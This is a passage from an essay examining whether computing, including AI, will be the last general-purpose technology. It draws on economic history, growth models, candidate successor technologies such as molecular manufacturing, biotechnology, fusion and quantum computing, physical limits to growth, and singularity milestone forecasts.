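Even so, a century of progress in a decade does not imply technological maturity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that a decade would be enough to reach it. The time needed also depends on how much remains to be discovered. Research at ten times today's pace would find all the remaining capabilities in 20 years if they amount to 200 years of progress at today's pace, but it would take 1,000 years if they amount to 10,000 years' worth.

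Their scenario is evidence against the idea that computing is the last general-purpose technology. The century they propose to compress, from 1925 to 2025, included the electronic computer and the internet. If the next century of progress is similar, it will also include general-purpose technologies, and compressing it into a decade would bring them sooner. Even if machines reached maturity soon afterwards, the last general-purpose technology would be one they invented along the way. AI itself could be the last only if no others were left to find.

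### Research that has to wait

Much research cannot go faster than its experiments. Suppose an advance requires twenty experiments that can't be run at the same time, because each depends on the result of the one before. If each experiment takes four years of thought and preparation and one year to run, the advance takes a hundred years. If machines made the thought and preparation instant, it would still take twenty years.

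MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and shortages of equipment would slow progress, so they raise the necessary growth in AI research effort to 10,000-fold. They also argue that researchers could replace some experiments with simulations and get more out of existing data. When experiments are scarce, they say, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the best ones. They also expect companies to build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots.

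Their main reply is that overall progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all, rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could still add up to a century's worth of progress overall.

That works for a century of progress but not for maturity. A civilisation is technologically mature only when every important field is finished, so the date depends on the slowest field, not the average. To find out whether a treatment given at 30 prevents dementia at 80, doctors have to wait fifty years unless they discover an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. Machines might find such a sign, but they would need a similar shortcut for every important slow experiment.

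### Do combinations ever run out?

There are also alternatives to the assumption that the box is finite. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new varieties a plant breeder gets by crossing existing ones. Each successful new idea then increases the number of possible combinations.

Suppose people start with 100 ideas, try every pair, and find that 2 percent of the pairs produce a useful new idea. There are 4,950 pairs, so they get 99 new ideas, for a total of 199. Trying all the new pairs brings the total to 494, and a third round brings it to 2,535. The total doubles in the first round and rises fivefold in the third.

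The work grows just as quickly. The third round has about 102,000 new pairs to try, twenty times as many as the first. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones, not a shortage of ideas.

Machine researchers would ease this limit. They could test far more combinations than people can, and one machine could draw on knowledge from many fields whose experts rarely talk to each other. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI might even make ideas easier to find. If so, it would start a long period of invention rather than bring invention to an early end.

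People could have endless combinations to try and still run out of important ones. For example, an engineer can design any number of circuits that take two inputs, each on or off, and give one output, but these circuits can do only 16 different jobs. This is because the two inputs can be set in four ways, and the output for each can be on or off. Every further circuit does one of the same 16 jobs, though perhaps more cheaply. Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, which correspond to the jobs, so it could be true even if people never ran out of new designs.

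The same example shows why a finite number may not be a practical limit. With eight inputs instead of two, the number of possible jobs rises from 16 to about 10^77. No machine could try them all, but most would be useless, so whether general-purpose inventions run out soon depends on how many possible capabilities are important. Neither Bostrom nor Weitzman offers a way to count the important ones.

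The economist W. Brian Arthur also thinks that technologies develop mainly by combination, and he tested the idea with the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak in 2006. As Arthur (2016) describes it, their program started with one simple component, a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. The program joined components at random, kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs, and used it as a component in later circuits. According to STIAS, a South African research institute, the program eventually produced complicated circuits such as 8-bit adders, which add two eight-digit binary numbers.

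The experiment shows that blind combination can produce complex circuits when it can build on its own earlier successes. But Arthur and Polak supplied the list of needs, and every circuit the program found was still an arrangement of NAND gates. The program could not have discovered a better material for making those gates, however long it ran.

In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), Arthur describes a second source of new technology besides combination. People occasionally learn to use a newly discovered natural phenomenon, which gives them components they could not have made by rearranging old ones. Most new technologies serve only their own purpose, but a few become building blocks for many others. Electricity came from discoveries of this kind, after centuries of experiments on magnets, sparks and currents. Machines can quickly search through combinations of known components, but they will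 usually have to run an experiment and wait for the result to discover a new phenomenon.

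## Whether general-purpose inventions will keep coming after computing

The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, and four of them came after the computer. Nobody can count the important capabilities still undiscovered, so any forecast of whether more such technologies will follow depends on how reliable such a list is and on whether invention is getting harder.

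### Twenty-four technologies in 11,000 years

| Period | Technologies and approximate dates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 9000–1200 BC | Domestication of plants (9000–8000 BC) and animals (8500–7500 BC), smelting of ore (8000–7000 BC), wheel (4000–3000 BC), writing (3400–3200 BC), bronze (2800 BC), iron (1200 BC) | 7 |
| AD 500–1600 | Water wheel (early Middle Ages), three-masted sailing ship (15th century), printing (16th century) | 3 |
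| 1750–1900 | Steam engine and factory system (late 18th century), railways and iron steamships (mid-19th century), internal combustion engine and electricity (late 19th century) | 6 |
| 1900–2000 | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, Internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| After 2000 | Nanotechnology | 1 |

Some copies of the list add money and AI, for a total of 26, but the book has only 24 entries and includes neither. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models, also gives the book's total as 24.

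The dates show roughly when a technology came into wide use, which could be long after its invention. The list has the water wheel in the early Middle Ages, but *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2017) dates water power in the West to the first century BC. According to Unger's *Ships, shipping, technological change and global economic growth, 1400-1800*, shipbuilders knew the essential parts of the three-masted ship by 1400, but the design could not yet compete with many older ones. A technology invented in 1995 might therefore still be too new to recognise as general-purpose.

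The entries get much closer together over time. Before 1200 BC there was about one every 1,100 years. From 1750 to 1900 there was one every 25 years, and in the twentieth century there was one every 14 years.

### From a count to a forecast

Computing will probably not be the last general-purpose invention. The simplest reason to expect more is that such inventions have kept appearing for 11,000 years and have lately come faster. They continued after steam and electricity, although few people in 1900 could have guessed that the computer was coming.

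Suppose new general-purpose technologies arrive at random, at a constant average rate. The list has 13 entries between 1750 and 2000, or about one every 19 years. The chance that none arrives in the next t years is then e^(−t/19), which is about 7 percent for 50 years and less than 1 percent for a century.

The calculation is only as reliable as the list, which is more detailed for recent centuries. The list has separate entries for the internal combustion engine and for the motor vehicles and aeroplanes that relied on it, but only one entry for writing and none for the alphabet or paper. *Position* notes that technologies often contain other technologies, so it is hard to say where one ends and another begins.

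We can reduce this bias by grouping each technology with the one it grew out of. Railways and iron steamships then go with the steam engine, motor vehicles and aeroplanes with the internal combustion engine, mass production and lean production with the factory system, and the Internet with the computer. The 13 entries become six, and the acceleration disappears. Four of the six date from 1750 to 1900, about one every 38 years, and only two, the computer and biotechnology, from the twentieth century.

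Some economists accept only steam, electricity and computing, which lowers the rate further:

| Count for 1750–2000 | Number | Average gap | Chance of none in 50 years | Chance of none in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 13 | 19 years | 7% | under 1% |
| Related entries grouped | 6 | 42 years | 30% | 9% |
| Steam, electricity and computing only | 3 | 83 years | 55% | 30% |

The choice of list also determines how long a gap without a new general-purpose invention must be before it suggests that they have stopped coming. With the full list, a 58-year gap would have only a 5 percent chance of happening by luck. With the shortest list, a gap would have to last 250 years to be that unlikely, so even a century without a successor would be weak evidence that computing was the last.

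There is no neutral test for choosing which list to use. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, counts nuclear power, vaccines, plant breeding and space communications as general-purpose technologies, and none of these is among the 24. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) rejects nuclear power because too few sectors can use it, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that most researchers reject it too. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asked whether factory production is a technique. If it is not, mass production and lean production are also doubtful.

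The induction is stronger when it covers more than information technology. *Sustained endogenous growth driven by structured and evolving general purpose technologies* (Carlaw and Lipsey, 2011) describes five classes of general-purpose technology: materials, information and communication, power sources, transport equipment and forms of organisation. Technologies in one class often compete. In the early 1900s, for example, some textile factories were changing to electricity while most still used steam and quite a few used water wheels. Computing could be the last general-purpose technology only if no new one arrived in any of the five classes, which is a much bigger claim than that nothing will replace the computer.

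But a class can go a long time without a new entry. The list has no new power source after the late nineteenth century.

### What has followed the computer so far

The four entries after the computer are lean production, the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology. If at least one of them belongs on the list and is not part of computing, then computing is not the last general-purpose invention.

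The Internet is a network of computers, so it belongs to computing. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a metre across, was on the list as the book's forecast for the twenty-first century. Bekar and colleagues still called it an emerging technology more than ten years later.

Lean production is a way of running a factory with small stocks of parts and constant attention to defects. Toyota developed it in the decades after the Second World War, using paper cards to signal when a workstation needed more parts, so it owes little to computers. It later spread to hospitals and software companies. But Mokyr's doubts about the factory system would also apply to lean production.

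Of the four, biotechnology is the best candidate for an existing successor to computing, if its uses are broad enough. It began in the 1970s with enzymes that cut DNA, not with software.

Bekar and colleagues also name robotisation as an emerging general-purpose technology, and note that computers and electricity make all three of the emerging technologies they name possible. A robot without a computer only repeats one movement, so robotisation is better counted as computing applied to physical work.

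Early judgments about whether a technology is general-purpose can quickly go out of date. In 2023, *Position* found it hard to call language models general-purpose, because few fields used them widely and it was too early to know what other inventions they would lead to. Little more than two years later, 41 percent of American workers were using generative AI at work. The next general-purpose technology may also be one that nobody now expects. Bekar and colleagues think that the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology was clear early on, but that the computer and the Internet were surprises.

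### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that research in the United States produces much less growth per researcher than it used to. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology, or of the whole economy's productivity, by the number of researchers working on it. For example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace in 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

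"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort in the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by about 5 percent a year, or by half every 13 years. If that continues, research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth steady. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by 4 percent a year, which would double it only about every 18 years.

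Falling returns within one technology are normal and do not mean that the next one will not arrive. Ruttan describes three cycles of sugarcane breeding since the mid-nineteenth century. Within each cycle, breeders had to work harder and harder for each improvement in yield, and advances in biology twice opened a new cycle. Aircraft had a similar history. Piston engines and propellers matured with the Douglas DC-3 of 1935, then jets restarted progress until they matured with the Boeing 747 in 1969.

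The figure for the whole economy is harder to dismiss, because it covers decades in which the computer, the Internet and biotechnology appeared, and research productivity still fell. If new technologies regularly restored research productivity, as in sugarcane, the average should have recovered at some point.

Mokyr doubts the productivity figures. Statisticians designed them for an economy of wheat and steel, and he thinks they miss more and more of what new technology does. American patents grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1997 and 2015, over five times as fast as measured productivity. He admits patents are a flawed measure too. They are especially weak evidence here, because companies that find fewer big ideas may patent more small ones.

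Mokyr's argument about instruments is better. New technology lets scientists observe things they could not observe before, and what they find makes further technology possible. The telescope, the microscope and the barometer made much of the seventeenth-century scientific revolution possible. X-ray crystallography, which reveals how atoms are arranged in a crystal, led to the discovery of DNA's structure and contributed to 29 other Nobel Prize-winning projects. There would be no biotechnology without the discovery of DNA's structure. Mokyr accepts that tinkering alone would eventually run into diminishing returns, but he thinks this cycle between science and technology prevents them.

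But instruments have also become more expensive. Galileo ground his own lenses, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion. So the cycle can keep producing discoveries even though each one takes more effort, as Bloom and his colleagues found.

Economists have modelled both outcomes. Carlaw and Lipsey describe a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg in which each new general-purpose technology has less effect than the one before and growth falls towards zero. All the technologies help to make the same final product, so returns diminish as more are added. If output rose with the square root of the number of such technologies, the fifth would raise it by 12 percent and the twenty-fifth by only 2 percent. Carlaw and Lipsey reject this as contrary to history. In their own model, a new technology can matter more or less than any earlier one, so growth need not fade. Neither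 model can show how important the next technology will be, because each result follows from how the modellers chose to combine old technologies with new ones.

### Who would pay for the next one?

Ruttan feared that the United States would stop producing general-purpose technologies for lack of money, even if plenty remained to be found. Most of the twentieth century's needed several decades of public support before they were useful, often through military research and purchases. Private investors rarely wait even ten years, and much of the profit from the technologies they fund goes to other companies.

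There have been exceptions. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the director of research at Bell Laboratories, saw that vacuum tubes would one day limit telephone switching and assigned the physicist William Shockley to find an alternative. That research led to the transistor. But Bell belonged to a telephone monopoly, and Ruttan notes that many companies once known for their laboratories had nearly abandoned basic research by the end of the 1990s.

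Ruttan did not expect the government to fill the gap. Adjusted for inflation, military procurement had fallen to less than half its 1985 peak, and civilian programmes had trouble surviving politically. The Advanced Technology Program, which shared the cost of risky industrial projects, nearly lost its funding in 2006. Ruttan predicted that historians of American technology in the first half of the twenty-first century would write about applications of existing technologies rather than revolutionary new technologies.

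Halfway through that period, Ruttan's forecast has a mixed record. In 2008 he saw signs that computing was approaching maturity, and he doubted that private companies would pay for anything revolutionary. Large technology firms have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing for AI. But universities and public agencies paid for much of the early research on neural networks, as his account would suggest, and the companies spent heavily only once they could expect to sell something. If AI counts as part of computing, his prediction about new general-purpose technologies could still come true.

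But his argument applies to one country, and a successor to computing needs only one patient backer in any country. Mokyr expects scientists to move to wherever they can do their best work, and he points out that a new idea is now available everywhere almost at once. AI could also make patience less important by shortening research. If it cut a twenty-year project to five years, ordinary investors might pay for it.

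### A surge every fifty years

The economist Carlota Perez thinks new technologies arrive in clusters, partly because of how investors behave. In her account, each surge begins when a few inventions and a cheap new input, such as coal, oil or microchips, attract investors. They put too much money into the new industries, creating a financial bubble that eventually bursts. Over the following decades, governments and businesses adapt, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. Eventually demand for its products is largely met and profits fall. Investors with idle money then look for something new, which helps to start the next surge.

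She counts five surges since 1771. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone summarise a similar list by the physicist and economist Robert Ayres:

| Main technologies | Start, according to Perez | Start, according to Ayres |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton machinery and early factories | 1771 | 1770 |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | 1825 |
| Steel and electricity | 1875 | 1860 |
| Mass production | 1908 | 1930 |
| Computers and telecommunications | 1971 | 1980 |

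Perez's surges began 33 to 63 years apart. If the next gap is within that range, a sixth surge should begin by 2034. The gaps in Ayres's list run from 35 to 70 years, so on the same assumption its next entry could come as late as 2050.

Perez has suggested that a sixth surge will follow the computing surge and will come from biotechnology, nanotechnology and new materials. She regards AI as part of the computing surge, which began in 1971, and thinks that surge's main benefits are still to come if governments direct investment well, for example towards environmentally sustainable growth.

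Perez's theory gives a reason to expect a successor, which a count of past inventions does not. But it explains the demand for a new technology better than the supply, because investors tire of a mature technology whether or not a replacement is ready. The theory also rests on only five surges, and their dates are loose enough that Perez and Ayres disagree by 22 years about the start of mass production. The AI boom fits the theory poorly too, because investors should make their most speculative bets early in a technology's surge, and this boom began about fifty years after the microprocessor.

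### Where a successor might come from

Radical technologies often start when someone realises that an existing technology will reach a limit, an idea Ruttan takes from the historian Edward Constant. In the 1920s, long before it was a practical problem, a few engineers understood from aerodynamics that propeller planes would eventually stop getting faster, and they began to think about jets. Today, the parts of a computer chip are approaching the size of a few atoms, and burning fossil fuels is heating the planet. Both limits have led people to work on replacements.

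People may recognise the limits of a technology and still fail to replace it. Hydrogen fuel cells, which combine hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity, had much of the potential of a general-purpose technology, and the American government promoted hydrogen heavily in the 2000s. But according to Bekar and colleagues, engineers could not make fuel cells efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt them.

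The table compares four more candidates against the six characteristics of a general-purpose technology. The entries are judgments about late 2026, and "if it works" means nobody knows yet.

| Characteristic | Molecular manufacturing | Biotechnology | Very cheap energy | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting technologies | Few so far | Many | Many for solar, some for fusion | Some |
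| Makes other inventions possible | Very many, if it works | Many, mostly in medicine and farming | Some | A few known |
| Changes the structure of the economy | Probably, if it works | Not yet | Perhaps | Unlikely |
| No close substitutes | Yes, for its most precise products | Yes, for many medicines | No | Only for certain problems |
| Used across most of the economy | Probably, if it works | No | Yes | No |
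| Starts crude and keeps improving | Barely started | Yes | Yes for solar, early for fusion | Yes, still crude |

AI may well help to invent the next general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* suggests that AI's indirect effects, through the inventions it makes possible, could be much larger than its immediate effect on productivity. Helping to invent a successor would not make computing the last general-purpose technology, just as making the computer possible did not make electricity the last. Computing would be the last only if every later one were part of computing, as the Internet is.

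Forecasts should account for whether a future general-purpose technology depends on AI for its invention. A technology that does will arrive late if AI stalls and early if AI speeds up research. General-purpose inventions are more likely to keep coming in either case if one can be developed without AI.

### Molecular manufacturing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed machines called assemblers that would build objects one molecule at a time. A tiny arm would hold a reactive molecule against the right spot on a larger structure until the two bonded, then fetch the next. Assemblers would be able to build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. A gram of assemblers that doubled every day would weigh about a tonne after 20 days, if it had enough energy and raw materials.

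Living cells do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the order they specify. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical arms would be too thick to control every atom around a reaction, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that ribosomes manage without such arms. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and make only the soft materials of living things, not steel or silicon crystals. Ribosomes show that programmable assembly is possible, but not whether it would work for most of what factories make.

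Researchers have used microscopes to move single atoms into place since 1989, and they have built simple molecular motors. But by late 2026 nobody had built a molecular assembler that could make a useful range of products. Ordinary nanotechnology is already used in chips, coatings and medicines, but it makes materials in bulk rather than placing each molecule. In 2008, Ruttan expected that even ordinary nanotechnology would take one or two decades to have a measurable effect on productivity, which means between 2018 and 2028.

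If assemblers worked as Drexler imagined, they could be used in nearly all manufacturing, construction and medicine. They would be a successor to computing by any definition, because they would make physical goods rather than process information. They might also be a product of computing, since AI could help design a machine with millions of precisely placed atoms, although somebody would still have to build the first one in a laboratory. Of the four candidates, molecular manufacturing would have the broadest uses and is the furthest from existing.

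### Biotechnology

A cell makes proteins by following instructions in its DNA, and those proteins carry out most of its functions. Biotechnologists can change the instructions by putting a human gene into bacteria, which then produce a human protein. Diabetics have used insulin made this way since 1982. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, biotechnologists can cut DNA at a chosen place, using an enzyme and a short guide that matches the DNA there. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, in 2023.

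Biotechnology's tools have improved as fast as computers. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 by the early 2020s. But it is doubtful that biotechnology has broad enough uses to be a general-purpose technology. Health care makes up about 18 percent of American spending, but prescription drugs are only around a tenth of that, and farming is about 1 percent of output. Banks, builders and schools hardly use biotechnology. Ruttan nevertheless called it the major new general-purpose technology of the early twenty-first century.

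He also gave a reason to expect less growth from it than its importance suggests. Much biological research prevents losses instead of adding gains. When a fungus adapts to attack a variety of wheat, for example, breeders need a new resistant variety just to keep the harvest where it was.

Biotechnology could become more widely used if microbes made plastics, fuels and building materials at competitive prices, or if treatments kept most people healthy and working for much longer. It now depends on computers to analyse genomes and increasingly on AI to design proteins, but its founding discoveries did not, so computing has helped this successor without producing it. If biotechnology is already general-purpose, as Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar judge, then computing is not the last such invention, but biotechnology does not yet qualify under a definition that requires use across most of the economy.

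### Very cheap energy

The Mercatus Center's *General-Purpose Technologies Are Key To Unleashing Economic Growth* names fusion as a possible general-purpose technology because it could provide almost limitless clean energy and raise productivity by making energy cheaper. A fusion reactor heats two forms of hydrogen to more than 100 million degrees, until their nuclei merge into helium and release energy. In most designs, that energy would boil water, and the steam would drive a generator.

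In December 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. By late 2026 no fusion plant was selling electricity. Even with limitless fuel, fusion power might not be cheap, because building the plant is likely to be the main expense, as it is for today's nuclear power. Solar power has come closer to being very cheap. The price of panels fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s, though a solar grid also needs batteries or another source of power at night.

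Cheaper energy would affect nearly every business, but the effect on each might be small. If energy takes 6 percent of spending, the sector-share rule implies that a tenfold fall in its price would raise output by about 15 percent. New uses, such as making fresh water from the sea or fuel from air and water, could add to this.

Neither solar power nor fusion requires AI, although AI can help to control a reactor, so cheap energy would not be a product of computing. However, it may not be a new general-purpose technology either. A factory can use electricity from coal, sunlight or fusion in the same way, which makes each source a close substitute for the others. Bekar and colleagues treat the steam turbine as something that helped electricity to spread, not as a general-purpose technology in its own right, and fusion would probably belong in the same category. It would extend the use of electricity,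 which is older than computing.

### Quantum computing

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both. Describing the state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers, more than a million for just 20 qubits. But reading the qubits gives only a single 0 or 1 for each, so the machine can't find the right answer just by trying every answer at once. A quantum program has to make the wrong answers cancel out, as waves can, so that the right one is likely to appear.

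Quantum computers have a known advantage over ordinary computers for only some problems. To find one marked item in an unordered list of a million, an ordinary computer needs about 500,000 attempts on average, while a quantum computer needs about 800 steps. The advantage is far greater for factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption, and for simulating molecules. Quantum computers have no known advantage for writing a letter or running a payroll.

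The main obstacle to quantum computing is error, because heat and stray signals easily disturb qubits. Engineers spread the information in one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones. In 2024 Google reported that making these groups larger reduced the error rate, and larger machines will depend on that reduction. By late 2026 nobody had built a quantum computer big enough to break standard encryption.

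Quantum computers could still matter well beyond computing if better simulations led to new catalysts, batteries or drugs. But they would work alongside ordinary computers, which would prepare their problems and interpret their results, and most users would reach them over the Internet. They are better described as a new kind of computer than as a successor to computing. If quantum computing succeeded and the other three candidates failed, computing would remain a general-purpose technology for longer, and it could still be the last one.

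## How many further transitions are possible

Computing could start a new era that is not the last. The number of transitions that could follow depends on how fast an economy can double and how many doublings the available energy and matter allow. Growth could also end for other reasons well before reaching those limits.

### Eras that keep getting shorter

Foraging lasted about two million years and farming about ten thousand, while industry is less than three centuries old. Hanson used this pattern to forecast one more era, in which the economy would double about every two weeks. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman pointed out that the revolution after that one could come within days and have a doubling time of seconds. Hanson's separate jumps would then reach infinity at a definite date, as a smoothly accelerating curve does.

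Hanson's own numbers give a somewhat slower sequence. Suppose that each era lasts for nine doublings and that the next is 150 times as fast, which is close to what he estimated for the past:

| Era | Doubling time | Length of the era |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Second | 2.2 hours | 20 hours |
| Third | 54 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Fourth | 0.36 seconds | 3 seconds |

All the eras after the first would together take less than a day, so infinitely many would fit into about four months.

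Roodman (2020) explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that equations that predict infinite output treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps, each of which reaches the whole world at once. Real inventions take time to spread, so output cannot become infinite, though it could still become enormous.

The time it takes to make things is a tighter limit. With plenty of food, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in about 20 minutes, so a doubling time of two hours has a precedent in nature. But a bacterium copies only itself, from ready-made nutrients, while an economy would have to copy its mines and power stations too. No known organism doubles in under a minute, and in the fourth era the economy would have to copy itself in under half a second. If 20 minutes is the shortest possible doubling time, there is room for two more jumps of Hanson's size, or for five if a tenfold rise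 in the growth rate counts as a transition.

### How much room is left

Energy and matter may run out before the economy gets that far. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky considers an economy that grows 2 percent a year, about the recent rate in rich countries. After 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Dividing a high estimate of the galaxy's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Other galaxies would not help, because nobody could get far enough outside our own in 8,200 years.

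Those 8,200 years contain about 234 doublings. At one doubling a month, the economy would go through all of them and reach the limit in less than twenty years.

Energy would limit growth much sooner if the economy needs it in proportion to output. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy in which energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century. Within 400 years, solar panels would have to cover the whole earth, including the oceans. People would need all the sun's energy within 1,350 years and the energy of every star in the galaxy within 2,500.

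A new energy source such as fusion would not solve the problem on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that at 2 percent growth, Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source.

Converting these dates into doublings shows how many eras would fit:

| Limit | Doublings left | Time at one every 23 years | Time at one a month | Eras of nine doublings |
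|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the earth | 13 | 300 years | 13 months | 1 |
| All the sun's energy | 45 | 1,000 years | under 4 years | 5 |
| All the stars in the galaxy | 83 | 1,900 years | 7 years | 9 |
| Several of today's economies per atom | 234 | 5,400 years | under 20 years | 26 |

The last two rows are out of reach for a fast-growing economy, since even light takes more than four years to get to the nearest star and about 100,000 to cross the galaxy. Settlers spreading at close to the speed of light would reach a volume proportional to t³ after t years. That volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Once settling more of space is the only way to grow, the growth rate has to fall.

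An economy confined to the earth therefore has room for about one more era of the usual size, and an economy that used all the sun's energy would have room for about five. Cutting the energy needed for each unit of output to a thousandth would allow only ten more doublings, or about one extra era.

Hanson did a similar calculation, assuming much slower growth than he expected. If the economy doubled twenty times, more than he counted in any earlier era of human growth, and each doubling took two years, the era would still last only forty years. He did not know how many faster eras could follow, but he thought growth would very likely reach fundamental limits within a few decades. Twenty doublings would make the economy a million times as large. The earth could not support even that one era's growth unless energy efficiency improved more than a hundredfold.

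Hanson's blog post *The End of Possibility* also describes what might come after growth. Innovation slows to a crawl, and people then live for trillions of years with possibilities that are known and fixed. He suspects that they will be much poorer than we are. The arithmetic implies that growth will end, but poverty would also require the population to keep rising until incomes fell back towards subsistence, as under farming. People might prevent that by choosing to have fewer children or by passing laws.

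### Growth that uses no more matter

A common reply is that an economy can grow without using more physical resources. Better designs save energy and materials, and people can spend more of their income on services. Quality can also improve without using more resources, since playing a good song takes no more electricity than playing a bad one. The Scientific American article accepts that these changes happen but argues that they also have limits.

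A fixed supply of energy may be one such limit. Suppose the energy supply stopped growing when energy accounted for 6 percent of spending, and the economy then grew a thousandfold with no change in the price of energy. Energy would account for only 0.006 percent of spending, and anyone with a 16,000th of the world's income could buy the entire supply. Unless people no longer wanted to use more energy, they would bid up its price long before then, and its scarcity would hold back growth.

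In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that value might not depend on matter and asks how much value 10,000 years of growth would require. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy became a person who felt that way for a whole year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total would be 3 × 10^77 times today's annual output. An economy growing by 2 percent a year would reach that in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he puts the number of seconds in a year ten times too high.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those people's years would have to become some 20 billion times better still.

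Karnofsky's argument, which he does not call a proof, assumes that 2 percent growth means 2 percent more of whatever is really valuable. Official growth figures may not measure that. Statisticians compare each year with the one before and multiply the results together, so enough small improvements could multiply to a factor of 10^70 even if nobody would ever value the final year's goods at 10^70 times today's. Measured growth might therefore continue after real improvement had almost stopped.

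A higher limit on the economy's size would let slow growth continue for much longer, but would extend fast growth only briefly. If the limit were a billion times higher than Karnofsky thinks, the economy could double 30 more times. That would take almost 700 years at the present rate, but only two and a half years at one doubling a month.

### Milestones that converge on a date

Other writers have looked for the end of the series in the timing of past events. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, lists 19 milestones from the origin of life, about four billion years ago, to the information revolution, which he dates to 1950. They include the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first use of fire, farming, the first states and steam power. He fits the formula

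t_n = t* − T/a^n

where t_n is the date of milestone n, T is the length of the whole period and t* is the date on which the series converges. The best fit has an a of 2.67, so each milestone is 2.67 times as close to the end date as the one before. The end date is 2004, give or take 15 years.

Starting from 1950, the formula puts the next milestones in about 1984, 1996 and 2001, and infinitely many more before the end of 2004. Even the latest end date within Panov's margin of error, 2019, has passed. Panov warned that the formula could not seriously predict the distant future, and that there is no exact method for choosing the milestones.

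Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fitted a similar curve to Panov's milestones and got 2027, so changing the method moved the end date by more than twenty years. He also used a list from *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found that the number of milestones per year was

2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. According to this formula, there was one milestone about every 49 years in 1929, and there should be one every year and a half in 2026. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, reports that calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers point to somewhere near the middle of the century.

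Korotayev's curve explains 99.9 percent of the variation in Kurzweil's list, but people usually remember recent events in more detail than old ones, and this alone can produce such a curve. Suppose someone picks events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so the rate of events fits 1.1/x perfectly, where x is the number of years before the present. This curve goes to infinity today, and a scholar who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found a curve that went to infinity in 1500.

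Kurzweil's list came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) criticises Kurzweil and his followers for not defining their terms precisely, checking their data or estimating their errors. Modis's own milestones are open to some of the same criticism because, as he notes, their dates are generally averages of clusters of events, so the spacing depends on which events he grouped together. The BBC's science programme *Horizon* considered his articles on the subject "too speculative".

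Modis thinks that growth that looks exponential is really the first part of an S-curve:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

X is whatever is growing, M is its ceiling and α is its initial growth rate. When X is small, it grows exponentially. At 13 percent of the ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 13 percent, which is easy to miss in noisy data. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but expects new ones to keep replacing old ones indefinitely. Modis replies that the whole sequence is bounded by a larger S-curve. The physical limits suggest that Modis is ultimately right, but we can't tell from them where the ceiling is.

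His own attempts show how hard it is to locate limits. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Nvidia's largest chip had about 7 billion transistors that year, and by 2024 the company was putting 104 billion on a single piece of silicon, about fifteen times as many.

Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, compares his milestone forecasts with what has happened since. Continued exponential change would have brought milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. This test is fair only if others would agree that nothing since 2008 qualifies. Someone who counted CRISPR or ChatGPT would score the forecast differently.

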